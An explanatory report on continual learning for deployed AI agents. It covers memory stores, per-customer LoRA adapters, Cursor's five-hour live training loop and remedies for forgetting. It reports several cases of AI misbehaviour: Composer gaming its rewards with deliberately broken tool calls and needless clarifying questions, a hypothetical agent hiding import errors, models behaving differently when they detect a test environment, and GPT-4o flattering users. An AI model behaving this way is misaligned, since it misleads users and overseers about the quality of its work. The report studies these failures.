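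OpenAI also has a background process called dreaming. *Dreaming* gives the example of a user who asks for a restaurant in Singapore and still gets suggestions for Singapore after flying home. The process is supposed to detect that the trip has ended and rewrite the memory in the past tense. OpenAI evaluates its memory systems on carrying facts forward, following preferences and staying current, and reports that the new system recalls relevant facts better.

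People can do some of this maintenance. Anthropic suggests that teams using Claude Tag have it review its notes every week, and keep entries short because long ones crowd out the rest. That is manageable for one channel, but in a store with hundreds of thousands of entries, people would have to rely on an automated process to decide what is true, and could check only a sample of its decisions. Growth can also hide good entries. As similar notes accumulate, an old one may fall so low in the search ranking that the agent never sees it.

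### Combining what the store holds

Retrieval probably struggles most with problems that need several memories at once. For example, the retailer's agent might have recorded, in different months, that electronics prices are in cents, that the garden department has moved to the electronics department's tills, and that refunds copy the price format of the original sale. If a garden refund then comes out a hundred times too large, the agent needs all three notes to explain the error. But a search for "garden refund" is unlikely to find the note about cents, which mentions neither gardens nor refunds. A capable agent could search again after reading the note about tills, if it suspects that something is missing. A human colleague who had worked there through all three changes might see the answer without searching.

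Background processes can look for connections between notes in advance. Spark, for instance, derives new rules from clusters of related rules. But a store of 1,000 notes contains 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Very few of these will matter, and the process has to guess which ones before anyone asks a question.

Some experience is also hard to write down. An engineer who has reviewed a thousand repairs may sense that one looks wrong without being able to state a rule, and a note such as "be careful with invoices" preserves little of that judgement. Training on a thousand examples can adjust many weights slightly without anyone putting the lesson into words. Letta itself expects agents eventually to use both text memories and weight updates, with training on the memories moving part of their content into the weights. Lessons that belong to one customer could be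 stored in a small adapter that nobody else uses.

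## Could each user or company have its own adapter?

If the retailer had its own adapter, its agent wouldn't need to look up the note about cents, because the added weights would already make it likely to convert the prices.

### How LoRA works

Each layer of a language model multiplies its input x, a list of numbers, by matrices of weights. For a matrix W, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing W and adding a correction built from two thin matrices, A and B:

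h = Wx + BAx

The layer behaves as if W had become W + BA. W turns d_in numbers into d_out numbers. A reduces the same input to r numbers, and B expands those to d_out numbers. The rank r is small, so the correction adds only r(d_in + d_out) parameters per matrix. B starts at zero, so a new adapter has no effect until training changes B.

In a model with 80 layers, LoRA could be applied to four square matrices per layer, with d_in = d_out = 8,192. At rank 16, each matrix needs 16 × 16,384 = 262,144 extra parameters, compared with 67 million in the matrix itself. All 320 matrices need about 84 million, or 168 MB at 2 bytes per parameter. Adapters for a million users would take 168 TB, less than three times the cache that one agent would fill in six months in the earlier example. Some adapters are larger, at around 1% of the model's size according to *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in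 Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025), or 2 GB each for a large model. Even at that size, a million adapters would take 2,000 TB of ordinary storage, so disk space is unlikely to decide whether this route succeeds.

### Many adapters on one server

An operator with a single adapter can add BA to W in advance, so the model runs at its normal speed. But each merged model is a full copy of the weights. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 merged versions of GPT-3 would take up 35 TB, compared with 354 GB for one shared copy and 100 separate adapters.

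To share one copy of W, the server computes Wx for a whole batch of requests together, then adds each request's own BAx. *Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) presented GPU code for this that handled 12 times as many requests as the serving systems of the time and added 2 milliseconds per token. *S-LoRA* (2023) extended the approach to thousands of adapters on one machine.

Speed depends on how many different adapters a batch contains. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found minimal overhead with three. *LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested batches of 256 requests on a model with 7 billion weights, and going from 8 adapters to 128 raised the time per token from 36 to 80 milliseconds. Part of the delay arose because the software reserved room for the full batch for every adapter, and fixing this cut the adapters' share of the computing time by more than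 a quarter. The slowdown mainly affects personal adapters, since 256 requests from different individuals need 256 adapters, while the same number from a few large companies need only a few.

The server also has to load adapters onto the GPU. Mind Lab's *MinT* (2026) describes a catalogue of a million adapters. One server keeps a few hundred of them in nearby memory, uses up to 64 in a batch, and fetches others from storage when requests need them. In one test, these fetches also slowed requests from customers whose adapters were already loaded, and at least one request in twenty took more than 20 seconds to return its first token. Loading new adapters in the background before offering them to users shortened these delays. But if someone uses an assistant only twice a day, the server will often have to fetch their adapter again.

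### When the base model changes

BA is a correction to one particular W. If the developer replaces the model, the correction may no longer fit, and if the new model has different layers, the correction can't be loaded. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with 19 people who had each tagged between 92 and 251 films. Each person had an adapter that predicted their tags. After an upgrade from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B, replacing the personal adapters with a general one for the new model reduced accuracy by 15.4 percentage points. In another upgrade, the architecture stayed the same and the old adapters still loaded, but accuracy fell by 7.2 points and 23% of previously correct answers changed.

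Retraining on the users' original tags more than restored the lost accuracy, but this requires keeping their data indefinitely. Heirloom instead has the old personalised model label past inputs and trains a new adapter to match it. On the film task, this came within 1.7 points of retraining. One such transfer for a larger model took 38 minutes on a phone and used a fifth of the battery. The new adapter also copies the old model's mistakes, and a company that rents its model can do this only if the old version is still available.

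Apple's experience suggests that even professional developers face this burden. Apple let them train adapters of about 160 MB each for its on-device language model, but they had to train a new one for every version of the model. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* warned of "steep requirements to train (and re-train for OS updates)". Apple then dropped support for adapters in version 27 of its operating systems, according to a reply in the developer forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*. The reply gives no reason.

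### How much an adapter can hold

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512. On small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA learned as quickly and reached the same performance, provided it covered all the layers. It also took about two thirds as much computation per training pass. On larger datasets, low-rank adapters ran out of capacity and fell behind.

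Even a rank-1 adapter was enough for reinforcement learning. The methods tested score each attempt once, at the end, and that score conveys about one bit of information. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each therefore provides about 320,000 bits, which is fewer than the 3 million parameters in a rank-1 adapter for a model with 8 billion weights.

In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured capacity directly by training adapters to memorise random sequences. Adapters on small models stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per parameter after long training. At 2 bits per parameter, the 168 MB adapter would hold 168 million bits. Thinking Machines estimates that memorising ordinary training text takes around one bit per token, so the 260 million tokens of six months' work would need about 260 million bits. In theory, one adapter could therefore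 hold more than half of those tokens word for word.

In practice, adapters seem to fall far short of this. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that a single large adapter could not reliably store an invented phone book of just 64,000 tokens. Dividing the entries among several small adapters worked well when the researchers specified which one to use. On questions about research papers, where the system had to choose the adapter itself, using several sometimes worked less well than using a single adapter that held everything. Back and colleagues conclude that adapters work best alongside retrieval, and rarely as a substitute for it. The retailer might therefore train an adapter to diagnose failed imports and keep the list of table names in a file.

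The training method also affects what an adapter stores. Tan and colleagues planted secret codes in the training data. Supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce correct answers, stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes. Reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from success and failure, stored none, because the model almost never guessed a code and so was almost never rewarded for one. Reinforcement learning can strengthen something the retailer's agent already tries occasionally, such as checking the currency units, but it's a poor way to teach it a supplier's account number. Supervised training can teach the number, but then the adapter itself becomes confidential.

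Researchers are also developing hypernetworks, which produce weights for other networks. A hypernetwork could turn a document or a task description into A and B in one pass, without separate training for each customer. This would make an adapter nearly as quick to create as a note. But the hypernetwork would need retraining for each new base model, and it could use only what someone had written down, so it would miss the engineer's unspoken sense that a repair looks wrong.

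### Training an adapter during deployment

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that updates an adapter while the agent works. The agent sends its requests to a server as usual. The server records each attempt, a separate program scores it, and the attempt and its score go into a buffer. Meanwhile, a second GPU repeatedly draws samples from the buffer, adjusts the adapter and loads the new version into the running server. Reusing attempts lets the system learn more from scarce experience. With one of the training methods, keeping attempts in the buffer for up to 25 updates improved learning, but keeping them for 50 made it unstable because the agent had changed too much since making them.

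They tested the system on 100 scenarios in which Qwen3-8B had to keep following complex rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them. The attacker adapted as the agent improved. The agent followed the rules 27.2% of the time without learning, 24.1% with past examples in its context, and 75.2% with the best training method. That method shows the model feedback on its attempt, then trains it to respond as it would with the feedback, even when the feedback is absent. The final test included scenarios the agent had trained on, so its 61.2% average on scenarios it had not yet seen is a better measure of how well its learning generalized.

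This shows that an adapter can learn quickly from a modest number of attempts, at least on one narrow task where a reliable program scores each attempt. Most office work has no such program, and customers often give no feedback. Some training methods also compare several attempts at the same task. That is easy in a simulator, but the retailer can't process the same refund sixteen times to see which way works best.

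Updating an adapter in the middle of a job also leaves the server with a key-value cache computed using the old adapter. *LiveLoRA* (2026) avoids recomputing most of the cache by putting the adapter only in the model's final block, so the cache for the earlier blocks remains valid. However, the adapter can then change much less of the model.

### What customers can buy

Companies can already rent much of what they would need to use individual adapters. *Sutton、OpenAI 联创押注的持续学习，有中国团队带着模型进场了*, published in July 2026 by the Chinese technology publication Founder Park, surveys the market. Thinking Machines sells Tinker, a service for fine-tuning open models with LoRA. Fireworks AI can host hundreds of adapters on one base model and choose between them for each request. Together AI fine-tunes with LoRA by default. OpenPipe, which the cloud company CoreWeave bought in 2025, automatically turned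 records of a product's use into training data.

An adapter that maintains itself would need the whole cycle to be automated, in which a deployed agent acts, finds a learning signal in the results and writes the lesson back into its weights. According to Founder Park, no team had yet got this working. Baseten (2025), which runs models for other businesses, described an attempt to merge rank-1 adapters into a model continuously, on the same GPUs that serve it. CLaaS completes the cycle in a laboratory, where a program supplies the signal. So the main obstacle is probably the lack of a trustworthy signal from ordinary work, more than the technology for training and serving.

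### One adapter per company or one per person

Apple advised developers to collect 100 to 1,000 examples to teach its model a basic task and at least 5,000 for a complex one. An employee who gives an agent 20 tasks a day, each yielding a usable example, would reach 100 examples in a week but need a working year to reach 5,000. By then, the base model's maker will probably have replaced it at least once. A company with 500 such employees would produce 10,000 examples a day.

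Companies also tend to have better feedback to train on. They can check whether the import loaded, the tests passed or the customer returned the goods, and they can pay someone to review the examples. An individual mostly gives occasional praise or shows irritation, and an adapter trained on that may learn to please the user rather than to be right. The film study shows that personal adapters can work with fewer than 300 examples, but choosing one of 15 tags is much simpler than running someone's calendar. The benefit also varied between people. In one upgrade, 15 of the 19 people did worse with the new model's general adapter than with their old personal one, while the other four lost nothing by switching.

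For both users and companies, the main attraction is separation. One customer's data stays out of everyone else's model, a bad update harms only the customer who caused it, and the operator can switch the adapter off. But separation doesn't protect outsiders if a customer trains an agent to help with fraud. It also means that two people can ask the same product the same question and get answers that differ in quality or safety, and that the operator would have to test each adapter separately, even if there were a million of them.

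If a company's shared adapter has learned from payroll records, anyone who uses it may be able to extract them, because the weights have no access permissions. A retrieval memory, by contrast, can check a user's permissions before fetching a file. Companies could keep restricted material out of the training data. They could also give each department its own adapter, though each adapter would then have less data to learn from.

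Company adapters for shared skills, with text memories for personal preferences and private facts, therefore look more practical than an adapter for every person. But thousands of retailers would each have to train their own adapter to handle mixed currency units. To train this skill once for everyone, the developer would have to change the shared weights.

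## What happens when a shared model's weights are updated online?

When a developer updates the weights that all its customers share, a lesson from one retailer's failed import can help every other retailer within hours, but a bad lesson spreads just as fast. Composer, the model in Cursor's code editor, is the best-documented product to have worked this way.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor first tried the method on Tab, a small model that predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company then extended the method to Composer, which carries out whole coding tasks.

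Most of Composer's reinforcement learning happens before release, in environments that imitate real Cursor sessions as closely as possible, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). These environments can reproduce the user's computer quite well, but the user is much harder to simulate, which Jackson and colleagues give as the main reason for also training on live sessions. Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models also sometimes detect that an environment is fake and behave differently in it.

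Each cycle of live training has five steps:

1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to users and records how they respond to its work.
2. It collects billions of tokens from these sessions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. It uses the rewards to adjust all the model's weights.
4. It runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
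5. If the results are good, it releases the checkpoint and starts again.

A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor could release more than 30 checkpoints a week. The company measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting rates, the margins of error or the number of updates behind these figures.

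The improvements are small, but the model was already good when live training began. It had to be, because live training needs feedback from users, and people don't use a bad coding model. Cassano concludes that live training can only improve a finished model. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for the training, describes it as a finishing touch.

### How Composer gamed its rewards

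Composer also found two ways to earn better rewards without doing better work. In the first, it exploited how Cursor handled tool calls, which the model has to write in the right format to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally threw out any example with a broken call, and Composer learned to write broken calls when it was likely to fail at a task. The discarded examples could not reinforce this habit directly, but the model's other responses to hard tasks often earned negative rewards. Training made those responses less likely, which left more probability for the broken calls. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

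Composer's other trick was to ask the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid the penalty for a risky edit by asking a question instead. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking them, and its rate of edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward function.

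Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to hide. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users complain when their work doesn't get done. This is true only of failures that users can see. Suppose the retailer's agent responds to a broken sales import by suppressing its error messages. The user is satisfied, so the edit stays in the code and the reward stays high until someone checks the accounts. Meanwhile, the update would spread the same habit to everyone's agent.

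### Does the loop still run, and has anyone copied it?

In August 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* still described releasing an improved checkpoint several times a day. That is weak evidence that the loop was running, since the sentence may only summarise the March post. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor the same month (Cursor, 2026). By November, the model menu on Cursor's *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software* page listed SpaceX's Grok but no longer Composer. On 30 November the product became Grok Build, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Neither company has said publicly whether the loop stopped, continued or moved to Grok.

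Others have copied the method only partly. The developers of RLinf, an open-source training framework, rebuilt the Tab system around Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that the model's average score on 1,000 test problems rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10. A model from the same series with 32 billion weights scored 6.5. But the project had too few users to learn from, so another language model supplied the rewards and graded the final test. Some of the gain may therefore reflect that model's preferences. The experiment shows that the software works but provides little evidence about learning from people.

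GitHub also uses developer feedback to improve Copilot's code completion model. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 12% higher acceptance rate for a new custom model, but that gain came with a new release, which doesn't require updating weights every few hours.

Copying Cursor's loop is difficult because a developer has to extract a learning signal from messy records, train on data that matches what the current model would do, and avoid damaging the model's other abilities.

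### Turning use into a learning signal

Tab has an unusually clean signal, because the user either accepts a suggestion or doesn't. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

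0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model learns not to make a suggestion when p is lower. The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Together, these figures imply about as many accepted suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions.

An agent's work is harder to score. If the user rejects the result of a 50-turn session, the developer doesn't know which turn went wrong. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and it gets worse as tasks get longer. Silence is also ambiguous, because a user who never replies may be satisfied or may have given up and done the job by hand.

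Live use also doesn't allow repeated attempts at the same task, as a simulator does, so a failure may mean either that the model did badly or that the task was nearly impossible. Jackson and colleagues say the signal is noisy and that they need large batches to make progress.

A rough calculation shows why. If users keep a share p of a model's edits, then the number of edits a developer needs from each of two versions, to distinguish a difference of δ from chance at the usual threshold, is about

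n ≈ 8p(1 − p)/δ²

Detecting a rise from 50% to 51% takes about 20,000 edits per version. Cursor could collect that many almost immediately, because Tab handled over 400 million requests a day. A product with a thousand sessions a day would need more than a month, and its developers might do just as well to wait for the next model.

Longer tasks may make each piece of feedback more informative. Composer's users typically responded within an hour, often to a single edit. An agent that works alone for several hours gets feedback less often, but on a complete result. For the retailer, "the import loaded and the totals were right" is a better training signal than approval of one line of code.

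### Keeping the data close to the current model

Cursor releases checkpoints so often partly because its training method needs fresh data. The method relies on a result called the policy gradient theorem:

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)]

Here s is the situation, such as the state of the user's code, a is the model's action, and R is the reward. π is the probability that a model with weights θ takes that action in that situation. For each action the model took, the training program finds the change to the weights that would make the action more likely and multiplies it by the reward. E denotes the average of these products, which gives the direction to change the weights to raise the expected reward J.

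The equation holds only for on-policy data, meaning actions taken by the model whose weights are being updated. Once Cursor updates the weights, the data it has already collected comes from a slightly different model, so it has to release the new model and collect data from that. In 2025, Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a Tab checkpoint and collect the data for the next step.

A developer can correct for older data by weighting each response by the ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the old one. This works poorly for long responses, because the ratios for individual tokens multiply. If the new model is 1% more likely to choose each of 1,000 tokens, the whole response gets a weight of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, and can outweigh all the other responses in the batch combined. Many training methods therefore cap the ratio, which stabilises training but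 leaves the correction incomplete.

In the live loop, Cassano says, the training chips sit idle for long periods while users produce fresh data. In a simulation, some chips can produce new attempts while others train on slightly older ones, and a training step takes 5 to 15 minutes.

This requirement will also become harder to meet as agents take on longer jobs. An agent that starts a two-day job with Monday's checkpoint returns its result on Wednesday, after nine or ten five-hour updates. Cassano expects Cursor will eventually have to lengthen its cycle for this reason. So as agents improve, online updates may slow toward the schedule of ordinary releases, unless developers find training methods that work with older data.

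### Learning without overwriting

Catastrophic forgetting is a particular danger for a model that updates constantly. The live data covers only what users are doing that week, so it doesn't protect abilities they rarely need. The loss from each update could also be too small to notice. If each update removed 0.1% of what remained of a rarely used skill, a year of updates every five hours would leave about 17% of it. Real losses may not accumulate so steadily, but a developer that compares each checkpoint only with the previous one could easily miss a gradual decline. It should also compare new checkpoints with one from months ago.

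Forgetting is a smaller problem for Cursor than for most developers. Cassano says the company cares only about software engineering inside Cursor, and it deliberately devotes the model's capacity to that. If Composer gets worse at medical questions or Portuguese poetry, few of its users will mind. A general assistant has to keep these abilities and keep refusing harmful requests, so Cursor's success doesn't show that the same loop would be acceptable for ChatGPT or Claude.

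**Replay** works because an update that damages an old skill raises the error on the old examples in the batch, and training then reduces that error. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) tested this on a model with 10 billion weights. By replaying a small share of old text and adjusting the size of the training steps, they matched a model trained from scratch on the old and new data together, using much less compute.

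That result concerns large bodies of text, added in a few long stages. Replay is harder in a live loop because old attempts at a task come from old versions of the model, and this is the stale data that Cursor tries to avoid. A developer can instead have the current model attempt the task again, which works for a simulated coding problem but not for a past conversation with a customer. Replay also requires the developer to keep old data, which may conflict with promises to delete it.

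**Self-distillation** uses the model as its own teacher, as the best method in the CLaaS experiments did. One copy sees extra information c, such as a correction or a worked example, and the developer trains the other to match it:

minimise E[log π(y | x, θ) − log π_T(y | x, c)]

Here x is the task, y is a response written by the learner (the copy in training), and π_T is the probability that the teacher gives to that response. The data is on-policy because the learner writes its own responses. The teacher is the same model with a hint, so it differs from the learner mainly where the hint matters, and training is less likely to disturb the model's other behavior. The teacher also evaluates every token, which provides much more information than a single score at the end.

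In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) taught a model with 7 billion weights several skills in sequence and found that it kept the earlier skills.

Cursor has applied the idea at a much larger scale. Composer 2.5 starts from Kimi K2.5, an open model with a trillion weights, about 30 billion of them active for each token. *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that when the model tried to call a tool that didn't exist, Cursor inserted a reminder of the available tools at that point and used the resulting behaviour as the teacher. This addresses credit assignment, because the correction applies to the turn where the mistake happened. But Cursor did this in training before release, and somebody or something had to write a correct hint, because self-distillation teaches the error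 in a wrong hint just as efficiently.

**Sparse memory finetuning** limits forgetting by changing very few weights. The model needs a memory layer with many slots, and it uses only a handful of them for each token. When new text arrives, the training program updates only the slots that are used heavily for this text but rarely for ordinary text. A fact about the retailer's prices would then go into slots that the model rarely uses for French grammar.

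*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin et al., 2025) compared three ways of teaching new facts to a model with 1.3 billion weights. Accuracy on questions about older knowledge fell by 89% after training all the weights, by 71% with LoRA and by 11% with sparse memory finetuning, which updates only a few slots in a memory layer. The model learned about as many new facts each way. This is probably the clearest result on forgetting, but it concerns isolated facts. A skill such as diagnosing a faulty import may depend on many parts of the network, and it's unclear whether a few slots could hold it. Most existing models also lack a memory layer, so a developer would have to add one and train the model further.

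**Nested Learning**, from Google Research, makes different parts of a network learn at different speeds. Fast parts adjust to the immediate context, slower parts change only as stable patterns emerge, and the deepest layers stay mostly fixed. For the retailer, a fast part might pick up this week's file format, while a slow part gradually learns that departments often disagree about units. New experience cannot overwrite the slow parts quickly, which should protect older knowledge.

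IBM reports that Google's prototype, Hope, predicted text more accurately than a standard transformer (the usual design for language models) and did better on tests of common-sense reasoning. The largest version tested had 1.3 billion weights. The tests show that the design makes a good small language model, but they don't measure how it performs over months of changing work. Gabe Goodhart of IBM says the results do not solve forgetting, though they suggest that spreading updates over several timescales can reduce it.

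**Self-consolidating models** decide for themselves where to store new information. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, trained a model with 7 billion weights to read a passage and write a list of up to ten of its own layers. The system then trains LoRA adapters on those layers alone, using statements derived from the passage. To teach the model to choose well, the researchers had it propose ten lists for each passage, tried all of them, and scored each updated model with

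r = u − λf

where u measures how well the model learned the new passage, f measures how much it forgot of earlier ones, and λ sets the balance between the two. They kept the best update and moved on to the next passage. After 50 passages, they returned to the starting model and trained it to prefer the kinds of lists that had scored well. The final model writes one list per passage, with no trial and error.

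It learned more and forgot less than a model trained on the passages one after another in the ordinary way. It tended to choose layers where small changes affect the model's predictions most. That is surprising, because an older method called elastic weight consolidation reduces forgetting by protecting the most sensitive weights. Perhaps a sensitive layer can store a passage with a smaller change, which disturbs less of what the model already knows. Wang and colleagues also tested a version for text without questions and answers, which is mostly what a real deployment would involve. This version is scored on how well the model predicts the new and old passages. However, a model can predict a document well and still be bad at the work it describes, and the score doesn't measure whether the document is true.

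Apart from Cursor's use of self-distillation, researchers tested all these remedies on models with at most 10 billion weights, usually with far fewer updates than a live product would make in a year. How the remedies compare with keeping the information in context or memory is a separate question. They also address forgetting more than they address the lack of a trustworthy learning signal.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have disclosed

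As of early December 2026, none of these three companies had announced that it updates the shared weights of its main models from live use every few hours or days. In 2025, Jain described Cursor's approach as unusual because most other providers trained on fixed datasets or paid people to label data, and released a new model every few months.

The companies do use some customer data in training. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and withdrew it within days because the model had become too flattering. This was a single release rather than continuous training, but it shows that feedback from ordinary chats can change a model's weights in ways that make it worse.

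Outsiders don't know how quickly each company trains on such data, what share of it comes from agents at work, or whether any of the three runs a fast training loop internally or on a small product. A company could do for one feature what Cursor did for Tab and not announce it.

They also have reasons to hold back. Business customers build on a particular version and expect its behavior to stay the same, a point Goodhart makes to IBM. Each new checkpoint would also need safety checks, and a general assistant has more abilities to check than a coding model. For now, whatever these companies' main models learn from deployment appears to reach users mostly through new versions.

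## How much learning does periodic retraining on deployment data deliver?

A new version of a model can learn from millions of sessions with the old one. How much it learns depends on which session records the developer is allowed to use and how much of them it can turn into training data.

### From a failed import to a new version

Suppose the retailer allows the developer to train on its agent's work. The developer collects the record of Monday's failed import along with millions of others, then filters out duplicates, personal details and sessions whose outcome nobody can judge.

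The rest can enter training in several forms. A session that went well can serve as an example for the next model to imitate. If users chose between two answers, the developer can train a reward model, a second network that gives each response a score r, so that the answers people chose tend to score higher. Under the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

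P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Engineers can turn a failure into a training environment. For the retailer, they rebuild the database with its mixed currency units and use a program to check whether the agent's totals are right.

Environments are probably the most useful form for agents, because the model can attempt the same task thousands of times. Patel points out that this works only for tasks the developer can replay. A thousand agents can each add a feature to an identical copy of a program, but nobody can rerun a court case or an election campaign, and the result may take months. So some of the experience that is hardest to get outside deployment is also the hardest to turn into environments.

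OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the rest of the cycle for GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's teams test many small changes to training separately and combine the promising ones. They train the model on good responses from people or existing models, then apply reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. They run automated tests and safety tests on the candidate model, have experienced staff try it, and then A/B test it with a small number of users.

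These tests have to score each old ability separately, because the average can rise while one ability gets worse. AI Engineer's *Continual Learning*, a guide for engineers, gives an invented example in which an update raises a model's average score from 65% to 76% while one of its three abilities falls from 85% to 70%. A developer that releases every two months has time to notice such a loss and train again.

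### How often new versions appeared in 2026

The dates below come from OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) and Google, except for those of Google's November releases, which come from Releasebot's copy of the company's announcements, *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The last column covers general-purpose language models of every size. It excludes voice, image and specialist models, as well as updates to ChatGPT's chat model.

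| Company | Successive models | Released in 2026 | Gaps (days) | Median gap | Median gap, all sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4, 5.5, 5.6, 6 Astra, 6.2 Astra | 5 Mar, 24 Apr, 9 Jul, 3 Sep, 17 Nov | 50, 76, 56, 75 | 66 | 25 |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5, 5.5 | 5 Feb, 16 Apr, 28 May, 24 Jul, 22 Sep | 70, 42, 57, 60 | 59 | 21 |
| Google | Gemini Flash 3.5, 3.6, 3.7, 3.8 | 19 May, 21 Jul, 13 Aug, 2 Sep | 63, 23, 20 | 23 | 23 |

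Each company released a new model every three or four weeks, but customers of OpenAI and Anthropic typically waited about two months for a successor to the one they were using. Google's releases were less regular. Its Flash models came quickly, but Gemini 4 Argon came 236 days after Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gemini 4 Carbon came only 28 days after Argon.

These gaps limit how quickly models could learn from deployment, but they don't show how much the models did learn. Most of a new version's gains may come from more computing power, or from training environments unrelated to customers. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe GPT-5.3 Instant, released in March, as reflecting user feedback on tone, relevance and conversational flow, but give no measurement of the effect.

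Fast releases also push customers onto newer models. On 8 October, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, eight weeks after releasing 3.7 Flash. According to Releasebot, it will start sending requests for Argon to Carbon on 15 December, nine weeks after Argon came out. Customers often can't return to an earlier version if a release goes wrong, though the developer still can.

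### Whose sessions reach the training data

Much of the most useful experience comes from agents at work in businesses, and the large developers exclude most of it from training by default. Under the terms in force at the end of 2025, OpenAI could train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opted out, but it did not train on data from its business plans or API unless the customer opted in. Anthropic had introduced a similar opt-out rule for personal accounts that August, which covered chats and coding sessions but not business plans or the API. Google used chats from the Gemini app, depending on the user's activity settings, and prompts from the free tier of its API. It excluded paid API use, as well as business accounts in Workspace unless the customer gave permission.

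These exclusions remove more useful training data for agents than for chatbots, because a company's records often show whether the work succeeded, while a personal chat might end with a thumbs-up at most. If the contract rules out training, none of those records can be used to train the next model. The developer can pay engineers to invent similar cases, and programmers on personal plans supply some real ones, but it will still miss problems that the engineers don't anticipate.

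Patel says that 30% to 50% of a lab's computing power goes to running models for users, and calls it wasteful that this work does so little to improve the models. Labs have to accept some of that waste to win customers, because many companies would not give an agent access to their accounts if the records could help train a model that their competitors also use.

### When users reward flattery

More data from users doesn't necessarily make a better model. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

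The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including fresher data and better use of memory. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose training rewards each answer by

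R = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

where w is the weight on users' approval. If an honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9, the honest answer earns more as long as w is below one third. Above that, training favours flattery, although nobody has changed how it measures quality.

OpenAI missed the problem partly because none of its release tests measured flattery. The A/B test missed it too, because it relied on signals such as thumbs-up ratings and users liked the new model. A test that uses the same kind of feedback as the training will tend to approve behavior that exploits that feedback. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

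OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery, to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics look good, and to consider an extra trial phase with volunteers. Flattery has remained a problem. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI updated GPT-6 for free users on 29 October 2026, partly to reduce overly flattering language.

### How one version's habits reach the next

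A developer can also pass a fault from one model to the next without users contributing to it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025. The habit seemed harmless until it became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

OpenAI traced it to "Nerdy", one of several personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses mentioned them about 78 times as often as other responses did. The reward used to train this personality had favoured metaphors with creatures in them. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem.

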